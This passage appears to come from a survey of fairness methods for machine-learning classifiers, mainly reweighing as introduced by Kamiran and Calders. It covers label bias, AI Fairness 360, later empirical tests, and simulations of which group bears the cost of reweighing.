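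Wick and colleagues assume that the true labels are fair and then find that fairer classifiers predict them more accurately, which can look circular. They acknowledge this objection but point out that a fair classifier need not be accurate, because one that guesses at random is also fair. They also dropped the assumption in a test on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida. They treated the recorded rearrests as correct, kept the difference between the groups, and added label bias. Enforcing equal rates lowered accuracy when the added bias was small and raised it only once the bias was large enough. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper, *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), recommended it for its ideas, although the reviewers found its experiments and technical contribution lacking.

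Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a learner can often find the best possible classifier despite biased training data if it must satisfy equal opportunity, which requires accepting the same share of qualified people in each group. They assume that both groups have the same true base rate and that the best classifier makes errors equally often in each. The training data omits some qualified members of the disadvantaged group, labels some of them as unqualified, or both. The result holds, for example, however severe either bias is, short of total, if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below a third. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to other data and classifiers if the best classifier is fair and robust.

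Demographic parity, the goal of the 2012 paper, does less well in this analysis. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are qualified, but the data omits half of the qualified women. A perfect classifier accepts half of the men in the data but only a third of the women. A learner required to accept both groups at equal rates would therefore produce a less accurate classifier. Blum and Stangl's claim that demographic parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong seems too strong. Changing a label leaves the person in the data, so under their own assumptions a perfect classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups. Favier and colleagues also conclude that aiming for demographic parity can recover the fair outcome when labels are wrong, but not in general when people are missing.

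Favier and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for wanting a discrimination score of zero. If the law requires it, complying means accepting a loss of accuracy. If the records are a distorted picture of a fair world, the aim is to predict that world's labels, and a fairer classifier can also be more accurate. In Kamiran and Calders's examples, a less accurate classifier would cost the mortgage bank money, but some of the employment bureau's measured loss of accuracy may not be real.

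In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) took real datasets with little discrimination, added known biases to the training data and tested classifiers on data without the added bias. They found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although how well each method worked depended on the type of bias. The result depends on the original labels being a fair standard.

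In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) studied 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. As the researchers forced their models to treat the groups more equally, predictions became slightly worse on the real test data but slightly better on test data adjusted to remove the estimated effects of race. They attribute the small loss on real data to the small share of Black applicants, about 5%, as Theorem 1 would suggest. The improvement on the adjusted data depends on their premise that the whole difference between the groups is unjust. Their labels also record whether a lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it.

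Biased test labels can also make a method look better than it is. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), Lenders and Calders presented a dataset with two labels per person, one fair and one from decision-makers biased against men. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), the longer paper on this dataset, argues that simulations are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. According to Legast and colleagues, that paper's early experiments showed that some methods that do well on the biased labels do less well on the fair ones.

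Fair labels are rarely available outside such experiments. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) accepts the argument of Wick and colleagues but notes that collecting true outcomes can be difficult, expensive or unethical, since it might mean releasing defendants to see whether they reoffend. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) instead ask users to state how they think the bias arose, for example that lenders wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants from poor neighborhoods. The program then trains a classifier to predict what the labels would have been without that bias. Users can take the percentage from expert knowledge or estimate it from a small sample that has both biased and unbiased labels. In tests with known biases, this method improved both fairness and accuracy on the unbiased labels. It requires the kind of assumption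 that Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid, but makes it explicit so that others can challenge it.

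## Reweighing as a standard baseline, and what later tests found

In 2018 IBM released AI Fairness 360, an open-source Python toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in classifiers. One of its aims was to move fairness methods from research into industry. The toolkit includes only one of the four methods in the 2012 paper, reweighing, which has since become a standard baseline for researchers testing their own methods.

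### AI Fairness 360

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes the first version of the toolkit, which had over 71 metrics for detecting bias and nine algorithms for reducing it. Four of the algorithms change the training data, two change the learning procedure, and three adjust the predictions of a finished classifier. Kamiran also helped develop one of the last three, reject option classification. This method gives favorable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavorable ones to the advantaged group in cases where the classifier is least certain.

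Reweighing takes very little code. In AI Fairness 360's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.preprocessing.reweighing*, one function counts the records in each group, with each label, and in each combination of the two, then computes four weights from these counts with the 2012 formula. A second function copies the dataset and multiplies each record's existing weight by one of the four, leaving labels and attributes unchanged. The counts are sums of existing weights, so the code also works on data that already has weights, as many surveys do.

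A tutorial for AI Fairness 360 applies reweighing to the German credit data, with age as the sensitive attribute. The gap in favorable outcomes is −0.17 before reweighing and 0 afterwards. It is negative because the toolkit subtracts the advantaged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's. Kamiran and Calders subtract in the opposite order and would call it a discrimination score of 17 points. The formula guarantees the zero, and the tutorial stops before training a classifier. In another example, Bellamy and colleagues compute the weights on one part of Census Income and apply them to the rest. The gap there shrinks only to −0.0119, from −0.2021, because the two parts have slightly different proportions. This gap is also measured in the weighted data, not in a classifier's predictions.

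By default, AI Fairness 360 treats German credit applicants over 25 as advantaged and everyone else as disadvantaged. Its documentation page, *aif360.datasets.GermanDataset*, credits this split to Kamiran and Calders' 2009 paper *Classifying without discriminating*. The tutorial instead puts 25-year-olds in the advantaged group, so its figures are not directly comparable with results that use the default.

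Bellamy and colleagues tested all nine algorithms on Census Income, German credit and COMPAS, mostly with logistic regression, which adds up evidence from the attributes to estimate a probability, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They repeated each test on 25 random splits of the data. On Census Income, with race as the sensitive attribute, reweighing improved fairness considerably with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness but lost much more accuracy. The gains on COMPAS were more mixed, and the results on German credit, which has only 1,000 records, were much less certain. Bellamy and colleagues still considered reweighing a good option for anyone able to modify the training data.

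Among other packages, Themis-ML includes massaging, Lale includes reweighing, and Wiśniewski and Biecek's fairmodels includes both forms of sampling.

### Why reweighing spread

Reweighing became popular even though massaging and preferential sampling did better in the 2012 experiments. The reasons are probably practical, though this is mostly inference. Reweighing doesn't change the recorded labels, so nobody has to defend an invented outcome. It has no settings to tune and gives the same weights every time. Massaging and preferential sampling need a ranker, so two studies that choose different rankers are in effect testing different methods. Ionescu and colleagues also describe reweighing as known for its simplicity.

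Reweighing also suits the classifiers that researchers use most. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications on reducing bias. Of these, 140 used logistic regression and 102 used neural networks, both of which can take weights. Only 13 used nearest-neighbor classifiers, on which weights may have no effect.

Being in a popular toolkit probably also helped make reweighing a standard baseline. Hort and colleagues found that 10 of the 15 most cited works in their survey had implementations in fairness toolkits. But the citations may have led to the implementations, since toolkit developers tend to pick already well-known methods.

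In 308 of the surveyed publications, researchers compared their results with another method or baseline, most often the same classifier without any correction. In 30 cases the baseline was suppression, which Kamiran and Calders had also used. Of the surveyed methods, 137 were each used as a benchmark in at least one other publication. The 2012 paper was among the five most used, and the only one of those five about preprocessing. Hort and colleagues count by publication, so comparisons with massaging or sampling also count toward the paper's total, and reweighing's share is unknown.

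### Tests on real data

The tests of reweighing vary in quality. Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, tried it with five kinds of classifier on Census Income and COMPAS. They concluded that it works mainly for decision trees, but their figures for trees are not credible. After reweighing, the trees' balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of positive and negative cases classified correctly) rises from 0.74 to exactly 1.0 on Census Income and from 0.66 to exactly 1.0 on COMPAS. The most likely explanation is that they tested the reweighed trees on the records used to train them, which a large enough tree can memorize.

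This would also explain why the trees appear free of bias on some measures and not on others. A tree that reproduces every label makes no errors in either group, so the groups' error rates are equal, but the gap between their rates of positive predictions is the same as in the data. For sex on Census Income, the reported gap after reweighing is 19.1 points, almost the same as the 19.45 points in the full dataset.

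In November 2025, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues reported a more careful test in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. They compared three ways of weighting the training data for a random forest: equal weights, the 2012 weights, and weights found by a genetic algorithm. They used nine public datasets, with 303 to 6,172 records each, and two from screening for depression after childbirth at a Los Angeles hospital. For each dataset, they repeated the comparison on 20 different splits into training and test data.

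The genetic algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, with one weight for each combination of group and label. It trains a forest with each set and scores it on predictive performance and fairness. It then mixes and randomly alters the better sets to make new ones, and repeats this for 50 generations, or about 1,000 sets. To give the other two methods the same number of attempts, Saini and colleagues trained 1,000 forests with each, changing only the random seed.

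For each method, they kept the forests that no other forest beat on both measures and calculated the area these cover on a graph of performance against fairness. A single forest with accuracy a and a gap g in positive predictions covers an area of a × (1 − g). If its accuracy is 85%, halving a gap of 20 points would raise the area from 0.68 to 0.77, so a useful reduction in discrimination should noticeably increase the area.

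The 2012 weights did not do significantly better than equal weights, whether Saini and colleagues measured fairness by demographic parity or by differences in false negative rates. The evolved weights often beat both:

| Performance measure | Fairness measure | Datasets where evolved weights beat both others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 of 11 |
| Ranking of positive above negative cases | Demographic parity | 7 of 11 |
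| Accuracy | False negative rates | 2 of 11 |
| Ranking of positive above negative cases | False negative rates | 5 of 11 |

This is a poor result for reweighing, but the comparison favors the genetic algorithm. The area depends on the best of 1,000 forests as measured on the test data, so methods whose forests vary more have an advantage. The evolved forests differ in their weights, while the others differ only by chance. On small datasets, a few equal-weight forests that did well by chance could also hide a modest benefit from the 2012 weights. The results apply only to random forests.

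Saini and colleagues also warn that a fairness score can improve without helping anyone. In their example, a classifier accepts neither of the two people in group A and three of the four in group B. With new weights, it accepts only one person in group B and still nobody in group A. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 75 points to 25, and accuracy stays at 67%. Assumption A3, that the overall share of positive predictions should stay about the same, would rule out this change. The 2012 weights preserve that share in the training data, but evolved weights don't necessarily do so.

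### Which group bears the cost

Ionescu and colleagues (November 2026) used simulated data to find out who loses when reweighing brings two groups closer together. Five of the six authors also worked on the 2025 study, so the two studies are not independent. In their medical examples, a positive label means that a person has a condition, and a false negative is a missed case.

They simulated 10,000 people at a time and gave each a probability of illness based on three attributes and group membership. Group B always had a base rate of about 10%. Group A had a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5% and made up a fifth or half of the population. They trained six kinds of classifier on 70% of the people, with and without reweighing, tested them on the rest, and repeated the procedure 3,000 times.

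Reweighing had almost no effect when the base rates were equal. When they differed, it helped the group with the lower rate and harmed the group with the higher one. The clearest harm was to a minority with a base rate of 13.5%. With logistic regression, the gap in positive predictions fell only by half, from 4.1 to 2.1 points, while the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap in false negative rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority.

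If a positive prediction means illness and leads to treatment, the sicker group gets more positive predictions, so it is the "favored community" in Kamiran and Calders's terms. Reweighing then moves positive predictions, and the care that follows, away from the sicker group.

The other classifiers followed the same pattern, with the minority's false negative rate rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree's gap in false negative rates was only 0.3 points before reweighing and 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterwards.

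Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case. Reweighing changes few predictions, mostly in borderline cases, where a change has little effect on accuracy. A developer who checked only accuracy and the gap between the groups would see the gap shrink with almost no change in accuracy.

#### Why small groups move furthest

The size of the harm follows from the weights. The odds of a positive label are the probability of a positive label divided by the probability of a negative one. In the weighted data, each person's odds are multiplied by the ratio of their group's two weights:

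W(g, +) / W(g, −) = [P(+) / P(+ | g)] / [P(−) / P(− | g)]

Rearranged, this is the overall odds divided by the group's own odds. The logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, or logit, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. Reweighing therefore shifts the log-odds of everyone in group g by

logit P(+) − logit P(+ | g)

For logistic regression, this holds in large samples if the model has the right form, has no penalty on large coefficients and can use group membership.

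The shift moves each group towards the overall base rate. A large group mostly determines that rate and is therefore close to it, so a small group shifts more. With a minority at 13.5% and a majority at 10%, the overall rate is 10.7%. The minority's shift is logit(0.107) − logit(0.135) = −0.26, and the majority's is +0.08. The table shows how the harm to the group with the higher base rate depends on its size.

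| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Shift in its log-odds | Rise in its false negative rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | −0.26 | 6.1 | 82 |
| Half | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 | 48 to 53 |
| Four fifths | −0.07 | 2.0 | 20 |

The same arithmetic helps the minority when its base rate is lower. For a minority at 7%, the false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0. This is closer to the situation Kamiran and Calders had in mind, where a deprived minority gains and the loss is spread over a larger group.

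### Why balanced data do not guarantee balanced predictions

In these simulations, reweighing removed the whole gap from the training data but only about half of it from the predictions. Islam, Fariha and colleagues note in *Through the Data Management Lens* (2022) that the 2012 approach relies on the classifier's predictions being close to the labels. They also found that the results of preprocessing can vary noticeably between kinds of classifier.

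The settings of the simulation explain why half of the gap remains. Belonging to the minority adds 0.7 to a person's log-odds of illness compared with a majority member whose other attributes are the same. Yet the two groups' base rates, 13.5% and 10%, are only 0.34 apart in log-odds. This difference is smaller because most people's other attributes already make illness very likely or very unlikely, so group membership has little effect on their probability of illness. Reweighing calculates its correction from the base rates, so it removes 0.34 of the 0.7 and leaves 0.36, about half.

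The weights change the mix of people in the training data as well as the base rates. Ill members of the minority count for less, so the weighted minority has healthier attributes than the real one. The classifier's average predictions are equal for the two groups in the weighted data, but part of the gap returns when it makes predictions for real, unweighted people.

The shift also works like a separate cut-off for each group. Lowering the minority's log-odds by 0.26 has the same effect as raising its cut-off from 50% to about 57%. For the majority, the equivalent cut-off is about 48%. But reweighing sets these cut-offs in advance from the base rates, regardless of how many people in each group lie between the old cut-off and the new one.

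#### Limits of the simulations

These classifiers used group membership to make predictions, which violates assumption A2. In the simulated data, the other attributes were unrelated to the group, so a classifier without access to group membership could not have told the groups apart. Ionescu and colleagues say that the effect of reweighing may differ in real data, where correlated attributes can act as proxies for group membership. This matters in practice because Lale's version of reweighing hides the sensitive attribute by default.

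The simulated labels were also accurate by design. If doctors screen a minority less often for postpartum depression, the records will miss more of its cases, and its recorded rate may be lower than the majority's even if its true rate is higher. Reweighing would then raise the minority's predicted risk and might correct some of the error. The weights depend only on the recorded labels, so they are the same whether a low rate reflects good health or missed diagnoses.

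Ionescu and colleagues did not test reweighing on real data or compare it with other methods. They recommend checking each group's error rates before and after using it. They suggest that if the aim is to miss the same share of cases in each group, cut-offs chosen for that purpose may work better, since these need not push the groups towards equal rates of positive predictions.
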